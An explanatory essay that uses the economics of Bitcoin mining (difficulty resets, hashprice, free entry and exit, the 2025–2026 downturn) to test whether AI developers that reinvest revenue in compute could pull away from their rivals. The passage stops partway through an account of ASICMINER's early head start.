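# The Bitcoin mining hardware race as a comparison for AI developers that reinvest revenue in compute

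## How Bitcoin mining works and what it is said to show about AI

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers around the world keep copies of its public ledger, the blockchain, and competing operators called miners update it. Each miner gathers recent payments into a block and races the others to add the next block to the ledger. The winner collects a block reward, made up of new bitcoins and the fees that users attached to their payments. Mining started in 2009 as a hobby on home computers. Within a few years it had become an industry of warehouses full of specialised machines, whose owners spent much of their income on faster ones.

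All that spending did not increase the total payout, because Bitcoin's rules fix the number of new coins per block however many machines compete for them. A miner who buys a faster machine therefore mostly takes income from other miners. A company that sells the work of AI systems can also reinvest, using the proceeds to buy more computing power, sell more work, and buy more again. The question is whether it could gain an ever larger share of the world's AI computing power, or whether its rivals' spending would cancel its own, as happens in mining.

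### Guesses, blocks and difficulty

To add a block, a miner has to solve a puzzle that can be solved only by trial and error, as Prat and Walter explain in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (2018). Each block has a header, a short string of data that includes a summary of the block's payments, a link to the previous block and an arbitrary number. The miner runs the header twice through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a number that looks random. If the result is at or below a certain threshold, the block is valid. If not, the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. A failed guess gives no hint about the next one, so a miner can improve its odds only by making more guesses per second. Miners call this rate the hashrate, both for one miner's machines and for the whole network.

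Miners changed hardware several times to make more guesses per second. According to Prat and Walter, they moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips in mid-2010, to reprogrammable chips a year later, and from 2013 mostly to ASICs. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip built for one task, in this case solving Bitcoin's puzzle. It is far faster at that task than a general-purpose chip and useless for anything else. A miner who quit could sell graphics chips to people who play video games, but could sell ASICs only to other miners, who face the same market.

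Faster hardware would flood the ledger with blocks if the puzzle stayed the same. Bitcoin's software therefore resets the difficulty, a measure of how hard the puzzle is, after every 2,016 blocks. The target is one block every ten minutes, at which pace 2,016 blocks take exactly two weeks. The rule is:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time the last 2,016 blocks took)

No single reset can raise the difficulty more than fourfold or cut it to less than a quarter. If the network's hashrate jumped tenfold overnight, blocks would arrive every minute, and the next 2,016 would take 1.4 days. The formula alone would then raise the difficulty tenfold, but the limit holds the first reset to fourfold. Blocks would then arrive every four minutes, the following 2,016 would take 5.6 days, and a second reset would multiply the difficulty by the remaining 2.5. If miners instead switch machines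 off, blocks slow down until the next reset makes the puzzle easier.

### What a unit of hashrate earns

The difficulty rule keeps the number of blocks at about 144 a day, and a separate rule fixes the new coins in each. That number began at 50 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years. It has stood at 3.125 since April 2024, which makes about 450 new bitcoins a day for all miners together, plus fees. How the miners divide this sum depends only on their hashrates. A miner with ten times another's hashrate earns ten times as much on average, as Semret points out in *Dynamics of Bitcoin mining* (2022), and there are no economies of scale in the guessing itself. The payoff follows directly:

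revenue per unit of hashrate = total reward ÷ total hashrate

Miners call the left-hand side, calculated per day, the hashprice. At a bitcoin price of $100,000, the daily reward is $45 million, excluding fees. If the network makes a billion trillion guesses a second, that comes to 4.5 cents a day for each trillion guesses per second. A machine that makes 200 trillion guesses a second would earn $9 a day, from which its owner has to pay for electricity.

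Prat and Walter write the same formula as P = R/Q. They point out that extra supply lowers the price in mining because of the difficulty rule, rather than because customers have had enough, as in most markets. Doubling the hashrate exactly halves the revenue per unit and leaves total revenue unchanged. Their version assumes that difficulty adjusts continuously, although it actually adjusts about every two weeks. They checked this assumption against the daily count of blocks and found no large departure from it.

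These figures are averages, and a single machine's results depend heavily on luck. In July 2017, on Prat and Walter's figures, the best machine on sale made 14 trillion guesses a second in a network making 10 million trillion. At that rate it would have found a block about once in 13 or 14 years, long after newer models had made it worthless. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their hashrate and split the rewards in proportion to what each member contributes. The ten largest pools accounted for about 95% of Bitcoin's hashrate in January 2025, according to *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues. Because a pool's machines belong to many owners, that figure doesn't measure how few people own the machines.

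In a simple example of the formula's consequences, a network has 100 identical units of hashrate that share a reward of $1,000 a day. One miner owns 10 of the units and decides to double its fleet.

| | Miner's units | All units | Miner's share | Revenue per unit | Miner's revenue | Rivals' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 100 | 10% | $10.00 | $100 | $900 |
| The miner doubles | 20 | 110 | 18.2% | $9.09 | $182 | $818 |
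| Everyone doubles | 20 | 200 | 10% | $5.00 | $100 | $900 |

When only the miner expands, its share rises from 10% to 18.2% and its rivals' revenue falls by 9.1%, though they have changed nothing. The miner's costs double, but its revenue rises by only 82%, because the new machines reduce what its old ones earn. This effect is stronger for larger miners. A miner that already held 50 of the 100 units and doubled them would own two-thirds of the network but earn only a third more revenue.

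If the rivals respond by doubling too, every miner returns to its original share but has twice as many machines to pay for and run. If the miner had kept its 10 units while its rivals doubled theirs, its share would have dropped to 5.3%.

The table describes the network after difficulty has adjusted. Until the next reset, a miner who alone doubles its capacity earns $200 a day while its rivals still earn $900, because blocks arrive slightly faster than intended. The 2,016 blocks then take 12.7 days, difficulty rises by 10%, and the figures in the table apply. If every miner doubles its capacity at the start of a period, they all earn double for one week.

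### The claim about AI developers

An AI developer such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs its models on very large numbers of chips. It uses some of this computing power, or compute, to train the next model and the rest to serve customers. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, January 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the business as a loop in which "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation", which brings better models, more customers and more revenue. Friar puts OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025 (the industry often measures compute by the electric power it draws). Over the same years, annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both would also have risen if investors had paid for the chips and the customers had come afterwards, so the figures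 don't establish that revenue paid for the compute.

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts where this loop will lead in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026). He estimates that compute costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic has taken in as much as $50 million from a megawatt. The surplus goes into training better models, which earn still more per megawatt, and the company that earns the most per megawatt can bid the most for the next one. Dylan Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to get half of all newly added compute by the end of 2027 and to control most of the world's usable compute towards the end of 2028. But to take 70% of the world's compute, the labs would have to pay far more than today's prices, and regulation that kept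 their best models off the market would reduce the revenue they bid with.

AI developers could earn such revenue because AI might do work that employers now pay people to do. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that if a single top-end AI chip could run the equivalent of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current wages, or about 15 times the market price. A newcomer without revenue would then find it very hard to compete with the leading labs for chips.

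All of this describes fast growth, which is different from pulling away. A developer pulls away if it raises its share of the world's total AI compute year after year, as opposed to growing in step with everyone else. For that, its own compute has to grow faster than the total:

share next year = share this year × (developer's growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output will still be eight times as large in a hundred years. To tell whether OpenAI's tenfold growth increased its share of the total, we therefore also need to know how fast the total grew.

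Estimates of compute growth also need care with units. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that the world's compute doubles each year in gigawatts while the leading labs' compute triples, which would raise the labs' share by half every year. In the essay on prices, Patel has both the labs' compute and total AI compute tripling, which would leave the labs' share unchanged. The two estimates of total growth probably differ partly because newer chips do more computing per watt, so growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing capacity.

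Developers rent much of the compute they use, so the relevant measure is their share of compute used, not owned. By that measure, the leading developers still had considerable room to grow at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Google and Meta owned roughly a third of the world total but divided it among frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal uses.

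Dylan Patel's forecast is about two companies combined. The claim that one developer will get far ahead of everyone, including its closest rival, is stronger. Forethought considers a scenario in which a single company outgrows the whole world economy, and judges it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". One possible early step in that scenario is buying most AI compute.

### The argument from mining

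Writers have compared AI chips with mining machines before, but to make a point about obsolescence. Rosenthal, in *Depreciation* (2025), observes that each generation of either kind of hardware does more work per unit of power and so makes the previous one uneconomic. Mining companies depreciate their machines over five years, although one estimate put the machines' economic life at 16 months. Rosenthal suspects the big cloud companies of similar optimism about AI chips. CoinGeek's *The AI data center boom* likens ageing AI chips to successive models of the Antminer, a well-known mining machine. Jones, in *Bitcoin Miners Turn to AI as Difficulty Squeezes Profit* (2026), reports that mining companies are themselves considering AI computing as another source of income.

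None of these writers asks whether reinvestment would raise one developer's share. Rosenthal comes nearest, in relaying an argument by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton that generous accounting helps established AI companies to lock in customers, and that argument points towards concentration. The case that mining tells against pulling away seems to have no published author. It can be put together from the economics of mining, and it needs four premises:

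1. The total prize does not grow with total compute.
2. Each contestant's share of the prize is proportional to its compute.
3. Anyone can buy the same hardware at the same price.
4. The spending comes from revenue earned in the race.

The conclusion is that reinvestment alone does not raise the leader's share. The following sections test each premise, first in mining and then in AI.

For example, suppose that 100 units of compute earn a total of $100 a year, a new unit costs $2, and every contestant reinvests half its revenue. Each unit earns $1, and the 50 cents reinvested buys a quarter of a new unit. A contestant with 40 units and one with 4 both grow by 25%. The larger one buys ten times as much hardware and remains ten times as large. In the second year, 125 units share the same $100, so each earns 80 cents and every contestant grows by 20%. In general, if R is the prize, X the total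 compute, p the price of a unit and f the fraction of revenue that contestants reinvest, each contestant grows at the rate fR ÷ pX, which does not depend on its size.

It does depend on f, which the four premises don't specify. A contestant that reinvests all its income while its rivals pay dividends will gain share, like the miner who doubled alone. But a small contestant can do this as well as a large one, so the gain comes from reinvesting more than rivals do, not from being ahead. Free entry is a further obstacle in mining, because anyone who expects a profit can buy machines and join, which tends to erode the income that a miner would reinvest.

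The argument also depends less on the fixed prize than one might expect. If the prize R doubled every year, contestants who split it in proportion to their compute and paid the same price for hardware would all grow faster, but still at the same rate as each other. With a fixed prize, growth slows, each unit of compute earns less, and one contestant can gain only if another loses. Mining fits this premise almost by design, because extra hashrate doesn't raise the reward, although the reward's dollar value has risen and fallen enormously with the price of bitcoin. Semret notes that the network could process just as many payments at any level of hashrate, though more hashrate does make the ledger more expensive to attack. In AI, extra compute can produce extra work that someone will pay for, so the total may well grow. That would ease the pressure on contestants without putting the leader on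 course to pull away.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that each competitor's share of revenue is proportional to its share of compute. Economists call this a Tullock contest, or proportional contest. Mining fits the description because every guess has the same chance of winning, whoever makes it. Dylan Patel's account of AI contradicts the assumption. If Anthropic can earn $50 million from a megawatt that costs $15 million, while others struggle to earn much more than that cost, then revenue depends on the quality of the model as well as the amount of compute. If more compute also produces a better model, revenue rises more than proportionally with compute, and the largest competitor grows fastest.

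Equal access to hardware has a similar role, since a lower p for one contestant has the same effect in the growth formula as a higher R. Prat and Walter could assume equal access among miners because anyone could order the machines and download the software. Miners differed only in the size of their fleets and the price of their electricity. This equal access depended on the few firms that make mining chips choosing to sell them to anyone. An AI developer could make access unequal by designing its own chips or by reserving a supplier's output years in advance.

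The last premise, that revenue pays for the race, is only partly true of AI. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reviews the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering and finds that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. It has therefore used up a net total of only about $10 billion of outside money, less than its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But its commitments to buy compute come to roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it will need either very rapid growth or outside money to meet them. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of funds. Outside money lets a developer grow faster than its own income allows. It could go to the leader, whose results impress investors most, or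 to a laggard with a rich parent company.

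## How entry and exit limit mining profits

The difficulty rule and the entry of new miners both hold down what miners earn, but discussions of mining often treat them as one mechanism. The difficulty rule keeps the number of block rewards constant, but it doesn't limit how much miners spend competing for them. Suppose the law let only three companies mine Bitcoin, and they agreed to run one old laptop each. Difficulty would fall with each reset until the laptops together found about 144 blocks a day. At a bitcoin price of $44,000, the companies would share about $20 million a day at almost no cost.

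Free entry prevents this, because outsiders would add a fourth laptop and then a warehouse of ASICs. They would stop only when the cost of another machine equaled its expected earnings.

### Spending rises to match the prize

Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018), in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, set this out as a formal model. They start from a standard model of a research race, in which several firms spend money to be first to an invention and the losers can't recover their costs. In the mining version, identical miners choose how much computing power to run, and the first to solve the puzzle wins the block reward. With N miners, each has a one in N chance of the prize. If that chance is worth more than the cost of competing, others join. Entry stops when

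number of miners × cost per miner = prize

When a block reward is worth $150,000, miners together spend $150,000 per block, whether there are a hundred of them or ten thousand. Difficulty doesn't affect this total, because it determines only how long a block takes. Ma and colleagues point out that cutting the target from ten minutes to five would make each puzzle easier but double the resources miners use per hour, since they would be competing for twice as many prizes. For a given prize, free entry alone determines how much miners spend. A monopolist could run the whole network on a laptop, whereas the actual network in January 2018 used about 40 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, slightly more than Hungary.

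The model represents the puzzle itself less accurately. In the model, each miner must complete a set number of computations, as if every guess brought the solution closer, so a slightly faster machine wins disproportionately often. Real guesses are independent, so a miner's chance of winning is proportional to its hashrate. The result about total spending still holds, because it depends only on identical miners having equal chances.

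Ma and colleagues also treat the cost of competing as a single sum, whereas real miners pay for a machine once and for electricity every day. Kılıç and Akar (2026), in *Capital Costs Protect the Network*, separate the two. As long as miners run their machines continuously, their free-entry condition comes to:

hashprice = capital cost + operating cost (all per unit of hashrate per day)

Miners usually quote the hashprice per petahash per second, which is a thousand trillion guesses a second. Suppose owning this much hashrate costs $12 a day, with the purchase price spread over the machines' life, and running it costs $18. Miners join when the hashprice is above $30 and, in the long run, leave when it is below. If the bitcoin price doubles, the hashprice jumps from $30 to $60, but entry eventually doubles the hashrate and brings the hashprice back to $30.

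The $12 includes the return that investors could have earned elsewhere, so zero profit here means an ordinary return on capital. Miners with cheaper electricity than the newest entrant can earn more. A high bitcoin price gives the others extra income to reinvest only temporarily, because it also attracts competitors.

### A ceiling that falls every year

How long mining profits last depends on how quickly miners can respond. Bitcoin's price changes by the minute, while mining machines last for years. Prat and Walter model miners' purchases day by day and predict the hashrate from only the dollar value of the reward.

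Prat and Walter assume that miners can't resell their machines and, to keep the model simple, that they never switch them off. Machines improve at a constant rate, so the price of a unit of hashrate and the electricity needed to run it both fall by the same percentage every year. The reward fluctuates randomly around a trend, mostly because the bitcoin price does.

A prospective buyer compares the price of a machine with the revenue it should earn over its life after electricity, allowing for the fall in revenue as better machines join the network. The purchase breaks even at a certain hashprice, or revenue per unit of hashrate, and nobody buys below that level. When the hashprice reaches it, new miners enter, difficulty rises and the hashprice falls back. The break-even level is therefore a ceiling on the hashprice. This ceiling falls every year at the rate of technical progress, because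 later entrants pay less for their machines and electricity and so need less revenue.

The model gives a simple rule for the hashrate:

hashrate today = the larger of yesterday's hashrate and (today's reward ÷ today's ceiling)

For example, suppose that miners share $45 million a day and the ceiling is $50 per petahash per second. If revenue is at the ceiling, the network has 900,000 petahashes per second. Over the next year machines become twice as good, which lowers the ceiling to $25. The outcome depends on the reward:

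| Daily reward a year later | Hashrate (petahashes per second) | Hashprice | What miners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 million | 1,800,000 | $25 | Buy until the hashrate has doubled |
| $22.5 million | 900,000 | $25 | Buy nothing, but are about to |
| $18 million | 900,000 | $20 | Buy nothing until the price recovers or machines improve |

In every case, someone who bought at the start has lost at least half of the machine's revenue. The bitcoin price would have to double within the year to delay this loss, and even then new miners would enter, because the ceiling would still be $25 at a reward of $90 million.

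Buyers anticipate the decline, so when machines improve faster, the ceiling starts higher relative to a machine's cost, because a miner has to earn back the purchase price sooner. A more volatile bitcoin price also raises the ceiling. Entry limits the gains from a price rise while existing miners bear the full loss from a fall, so wider swings lower a machine's expected revenue. Firms in many industries would wait before investing under such uncertainty, but miners in Prat and Walter's model can't profit from waiting, because a competitor would buy as soon as the purchase broke even.

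### How well the model fits

Prat and Walter tested the model on data from April 2011 to January 2013, when miners mainly used graphics chips, and from October 2014 to March 2017, when miners mostly used ASICs. They left out the changeover because machines improved much too fast during it for a constant rate of improvement to describe.

For each period they chose the rate of progress and the starting ceiling that best reproduced the daily hashrate. The estimated rates were 1.18 and 0.76 a year, compounded continuously, so the price of a unit of hashrate fell by a factor of about 3.3 a year in the first period and 2.1 in the second. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in performance every two years, would give a rate of about 0.35. The estimated cost of buying and running hardware that makes one trillion guesses a second, with future electricity bills discounted to the date of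 purchase, fell from $5.6 million at the start of the first period to $1,825 at the start of the second.

The estimates also suggest that better machines accounted for about four-fifths of the hashrate's long-run growth in the second period, and a larger dollar reward for the rest. The reward grew at a trend rate of 0.19 a year and machines improved at 0.76. When revenue is at the ceiling, the hashrate grows at the sum of these two rates.

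With only two adjustable numbers, the model stayed close to 608 daily observations in the first period and 913 in the second. Prat and Walter then fitted it to only the early part of the second period and used it to predict the rest. The predictions stayed close to the actual hashrate even when the fitting period was short. Because the model still received the actual bitcoin price every day, the test shows that it can predict how miners respond to prices, but not that it can predict the hashrate when future prices are unknown. The first period couldn't provide a similar test because the hashrate rose only near the beginning and end of that period.

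The model did worst around the halving of July 2016. Miners knew in advance that the number of new coins per block would halve, but the model assumes that the change surprises them. It also failed when the bitcoin price jumped by 30% or more in a day. Manufacturers couldn't deliver machines quickly enough, so revenue stayed above the model's ceiling for a while and existing miners earned the excess. The actual hashrate also sometimes fell, which is impossible in the model because it assumes that miners never switch off their machines.

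In the published 2021 version of their paper, Prat and Walter add that miners invested "a significant share" of their rewards in equipment and made only limited profits from creating new coins. Garratt and van Oordt (2020), in *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies*, cite a 2019 draft by Prat and Walter in which fixed costs, mainly hardware, make up about two-thirds of the total cost of mining, valued at the time of entry. Since miners in the model enter when expected revenue equals total cost, fixed costs would also have taken about two-thirds of their expected revenue. The share of their actual revenue could have been higher or lower, depending on how the bitcoin price then moved.

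### When to switch a machine off

Once a miner owns a machine, its purchase price no longer affects the decision to run it. Running it makes sense as long as it earns more than its electricity costs. Manufacturers state a machine's efficiency in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy it uses for a trillion guesses. A petahash per second is a thousand terahashes per second, so at 15 J/TH it draws 15 kilowatts and uses 360 kilowatt-hours a day. In general:

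break-even electricity price = hashprice ÷ (24 × joules per terahash)

At a hashprice of $20, two machines compare as follows, per petahash per second:

| | 15 J/TH machine | 30 J/TH machine |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per day | $20 | $20 |
| Electricity per day | 360 kWh | 720 kWh |
| Break-even electricity price | 5.6 cents per kWh | 2.8 cents per kWh |
| Daily margin with electricity at 4 cents | $5.60 | –$8.80 |

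The owner of the less efficient machine would do better to switch it off, which helps everyone who keeps mining. If a quarter of the network's hashrate shut down, the next difficulty reset would raise the hashprice (revenue per unit of hashrate) from $20 to about $26.70. Exit therefore limits how far the hashprice falls, while entry limits how far it rises.

The bitcoin price can fall a long way before any miners leave. Garratt and van Oordt show that if identical miners entered expecting just to break even, none leave until the price has fallen by more than the fixed share of their total costs. If fixed costs are two-thirds of the total, the price could fall by 66% without any change in the hashrate. The miners would have made a bad investment, but stopping would add to the loss. An 80% fall would cut the hashrate by 40%. If miners could instead resell their equipment at full price, as with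 general-purpose computers that do other work equally well, the hashrate would fall in proportion to the price from the start.

Real miners differ in their machines and electricity prices, so some quit much earlier. Garratt and van Oordt still find the general pattern in data from several cryptocurrencies, where mining power responds less to price changes below a previous peak than to rises above it. After a boom, miners keep running the machines they already have and compete for rewards that are worth less.

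*Bitcoin Mining and Electricity Consumption* (Dai, Kou and colleagues, 2021) adds exit to Prat and Walter's model. Revenue per unit of hashrate then moves between an upper level, at which miners enter, and a lower level, at which they leave. In the simplest case, with no technical progress, the lower level is below running costs. Exit is permanent in this model, so miners accept some losses in case the price recovers. Real miners can switch off their machines and come back later, so they have less reason to run at a loss.

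Dai and colleagues compared the models on data from September 2018 to May 2021. They fitted each model to five overlapping 20-month periods and predicted the three months after each one. For the first period, allowing miners to exit reduced the prediction error, measured as the sum of squared proportional errors, from 14.8 to 2.7. It helped a little in the second period and hardly at all in the last three. A version that also included a steady inflow of miners who join regardless of profit did better in all five periods, though only barely in the last. The estimated inflow would by itself raise the hashrate by roughly 70% to 140% a year. The model doesn't explain this inflow, but Dai and colleagues suggest that some of these miners have surplus renewable electricity that they can't easily store.

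The comparison also casts doubt on Prat and Walter's original version of the model for these years. That version gives a rate of technical progress of zero when fitted to the last two periods, even though prices from Bitmain, a leading maker of mining machines, fell at a rate of about 0.26 a year. The online supplement to Prat and Walter's published paper includes a version with exit, but Dai and colleagues consider its simplifying assumption reasonable only as long as the hashrate doesn't fall much.

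Miners can enter the market and keep operating only where governments allow it. In April 2021, China had about 46% of the world's hashrate. The government began a crackdown in May, and within three months the country's share had fallen close to zero, which none of the models predicted.

### The downturn of 2025 and 2026

The bitcoin price has since severely tested these ideas. Difficulty, which measures how many times harder the puzzle is than at its easiest setting, peaked at about 156 trillion in late 2025. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026), it had dropped to about 126 trillion by the summer of 2026, the third-largest fall since ASICs replaced graphics chips. The hashrate fell from more than a million petahashes per second to about 868,000 in late July. Publicly traded mining companies sold more than 32,000 bitcoins in the first quarter of 2026, more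 than in all of 2025. All miners together create only about 40,500 in a quarter, so the publicly traded companies were almost certainly drawing on their reserves.

Using figures from the data firm Glassnode, Ishtiaque (2026), in *Bitcoin Price Today*, reported in late November that some of the hashrate had returned in the autumn but that it remained below its level of a year earlier. Difficulty rose again at the end of that month, just before the price collapsed. Bitcoin fell from $78,034 in early November to $59,818 on December 2, according to Hostetler (2026), in *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026*. By December 5 it had dropped to about $41,000, its lowest in nearly two years. Ivanov (2026), in *Bitcoin rebounds 8.6% to $47,700, still down 21% on the week*, attributes the week's selling to fears that AI could break the cryptography that protects the internet. The price partly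 recovered after Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement.

*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure as Revenue Falls Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that the hashprice was $19.04 on December 6, about 27% below the record low of a week earlier, according to an index by the mining services company Luxor. This figure is close to what the bitcoin price and the difficulty imply. Finding a block takes, on average, the difficulty times about 4.3 billion guesses. At a difficulty of 145 trillion, a miner running at one petahash per second finds 0.000139 blocks a day and earns 0.000434 bitcoins, not counting transaction fees. That is worth about $19.10 at the price of $44,007 in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin’s Dec. 6 Market Reading Shows $44,007.30 Quote and 4.12% Gain* (2026).

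CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* gives a hashprice of about $25.70 for November 30. At that day's bitcoin price of $58,576, the same calculation implies a difficulty of 143 trillion. The two results are close enough to make the reported hashprice credible, and they imply that the falling bitcoin price accounts for nearly all of the week's drop in hashprice. They also put difficulty about 14% above its summer level and 7% or 8% below its peak. At the price of about $47,700 that Ivanov gives for December 7, the hashprice would have recovered to between $20 and $21.

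Difficulty thus fell much less than the bitcoin price, which on December 2, before the worst of the slide, was already 34% lower than a year earlier. This is roughly what one would expect from Garratt and van Oordt's argument, although miners also installed more efficient machines during the year, which would have kept the hashrate up.

The 27% fall in hashprice cut individual miners' margins by a much larger percentage, because their electricity bills didn't change. Belov compares two Bitmain machines, assuming electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour. The newer Antminer S21 XP, at 13.5 J/TH, earned $5.14 a day and used $4.37 worth of electricity, which left 77 cents. At the hashprice a week earlier, it would have left about $2.63, so the margin shrank by about 70%. The older S19K Pro, at 23 J/TH, lost about a dollar a day. These margins leave out repairs, cooling, pool fees and the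 cost of the machine.

On December 6, the next reset was expected to lower difficulty by 6.6%. That would raise the hashprice to about $20.40 if the bitcoin price stayed the same, but the S19K Pro needs $27.60 to cover electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour. For the machine to break even through lower difficulty alone, almost a third of the network's hashrate would have to leave.

### Miners move their power sites to AI

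Large miners have another reason to leave, because AI data centres need sites with big electricity connections and mining companies own such sites. Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have all signed AI data-centre agreements worth billions of dollars. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* puts Hut 8's contracts at $26.6 billion. At a bitcoin price of $44,000, all miners together earn about $7.2 billion a year from new coins, excluding fees. Hut 8's contracts presumably run for many years, but their total value equals more than three and a half years of those rewards. Investors seem to like the change, since a group of mining shares gained 56% in early 2026 while bitcoin lost 17%.

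AI computing attracts site owners because it brings in far more revenue per megawatt than mining. At the hashprice of December 6, a megawatt of S21 XP machines would bring in about $515,000 a year. Electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour would take $438,000, leaving $77,000 to pay for the machines, the building and the staff. Dylan Patel estimated that AI developers pay $10 million to $15 million per megawatt for compute. That figure includes the AI chips, so a site's owner receives only part of it, but even a small part would exceed the margin from mining.

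Such offers raise the hashprice at which it makes sense to stop mining, because a miner who continues gives up the rent an AI company would pay for the site. Losing that rent has the same effect as a higher electricity price. If a tenant would pay the equivalent of three cents per kilowatt-hour more than the owner's power bill, 15 J/TH machines have to earn an extra $10.80 per petahash per second each day to be worth keeping there. Miners with the best grid connections might therefore leave while the hashprice still comfortably covers their electricity.

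Miners who move into AI can't use their ASICs there. They can scrap the machines or sell them to another miner, who may be a smaller operator with cheap power in a place that doesn't suit a data centre. If they sell, the hashrate drops only while the machines are in transit, so the remaining miners get no lasting relief. The autumn recovery in difficulty could reflect such sales, new machines, or old machines that their owners switched back on when bitcoin's price was higher. Difficulty figures alone don't show which, because the network records blocks but not who owns the machines.

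## What reinvesting in new machines did for individual miners

Free entry drives down the average return on a mining machine, but an individual miner can still beat the average. A miner who put every dollar into the newest hardware might have outgrown everyone else. A few companies are good tests of this, because they had ASICs months before the rest of the market and kept many for their own use.

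### Hardware from 2009 to 2026

*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) traces mining equipment from home computers to purpose-built data centres. The table below combines its figures with those for the most efficient machine in Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining ASIC Machines for 2026*. The energy figure for the ordinary processor assumes it draws 130 watts, Intel's rating for it.

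| Hardware | Date | Example | Guesses per second | Energy (J/TH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | From 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X | 33 million | 3,900,000 |
| Graphics card | From 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | 675 million | 300,000 |
| Reprogrammable chips | From 2011 | Board with four Xilinx chips | 860 million | 45,000–70,000 |
| First ASICs | Early 2013 | ASICMINER USB stick | 330 million | 7,600 |
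| Later ASICs | 2017 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 13.5 trillion | 98 |
| Latest ASICs | 2026 | Bitmain Antminer U3S23H | 1,160 trillion | 9.5 |

Graphics cards made reinvestment easy, since anyone who could build a PC could add another card. Miners hung five cards over one cheap motherboard to spread its cost. When the cards drew more power than a house could supply, the most successful miners moved to warehouses. Reprogrammable chips used far less electricity but cost more for the same hashrate, so the savings took a year or two to cover the higher price. Many buyers never recovered the difference because ASICs arrived first.

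The first ASICs improved quickly because their makers started far behind other chip companies. ASICMINER's first chip used a 130-nanometre manufacturing process, while AMD's graphics cards already used a 28-nanometre one (smaller numbers mean smaller circuits, which need less energy). Mining companies could therefore make large gains just by adopting processes those companies already used, and they reached 16 nanometres by mid-2015. Between January 2013 and July 2017, the energy per guess halved about every nine months.

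After that, mining chips could improve only about as fast as chips in general. From 2017 to early 2026, the energy they used per hash halved about every two and a half years, and the halving time may still be lengthening. Bitmain's water-cooled S21 XP of June 2024 uses 12 J/TH. The U3S23H, due to ship 20 months later, uses 21% less. At that pace, a halving would take about five years.

New machines did not make mining more profitable for long, because everyone's machines improved. In *Exploring Miner Evolution in Bitcoin Network*, Wang and Liu calculated how large the network could grow in 2014 before electricity costs consumed the whole mining reward. With the best machine then on sale and average US power prices, the limit was about 1.04 million terahashes per second (TH/s), four times the actual hashrate.

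For December 2026, with bitcoin at $44,000 and a 9.5 J/TH machine, the same formula gives a limit of about 930 million TH/s, which is roughly the rate at which the network already runs. Machines are about 60 times as efficient as before and bitcoin is more than 100 times as valuable, yet miners are closer to the limit. They can operate this close to it only because most pay well below the 9.33 cents per kilowatt-hour in Wang and Liu's calculation.

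### Two miners and an entrant

Suppose miner A owns 60 machines and miner B owns 40. They split a reward of $1,000 a year in proportion to their machines, a new machine costs $5, and each miner spends half its revenue on more machines. A buys 60 and B buys 40, so both double their fleets and A still has 60% of the network. Shares always stay the same when miners reinvest the same fraction of their revenue.

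Now a third miner, C, arrives with $500 from investors and buys 100 machines. A's share drops to 40% and B's to 26.7%. Each has lost a third of its share in a year in which it doubled its fleet. As long as the established miners all reinvest the same fraction and pay the same price, the rule for each of them is:

share after = share before × (established miners' machines ÷ all machines)

A could respond to C in several ways:

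| | A's machines | B's machines | C's machines | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| A and B reinvest half, nobody enters | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% |
| The same, but C enters | 120 | 80 | 100 | 40% |
| C enters, A reinvests all its revenue | 180 | 80 | 100 | 50% |
| C enters, A reinvests half but pays half price | 180 | 80 | 100 | 50% |
| C enters, A reinvests everything and raises $450 | 270 | 80 | 100 | 60% |

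Even if A spends every dollar it earns, its share falls below 60%. To stay at 60%, it has to spend $1,050, so it needs outside money, as C did.

A could also try to get its machines earlier. If its 60 new machines arrive six months before everyone else's, it holds 75% of the network for those six months and earns $375 instead of $300. The extra $75 buys another 15 machines, which raises A's share after C's arrival only slightly, from 40% to 42.9%.

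### ASICMINER's head start

ASICMINER had a head start of this kind. According to Taylor, its three Chinese founders set up the company in July 2012, soon after the American firm Butterfly Labs began taking orders for ASICs. They wanted to prevent Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier and gaining control of the blockchain. They planned to run their machines in their own data centre and mine on behalf of shareholders, rather than sell the machines. They raised about $160,000 online, at roughly 0.1 bitcoin a share, and had machines running by mid-February 2013.

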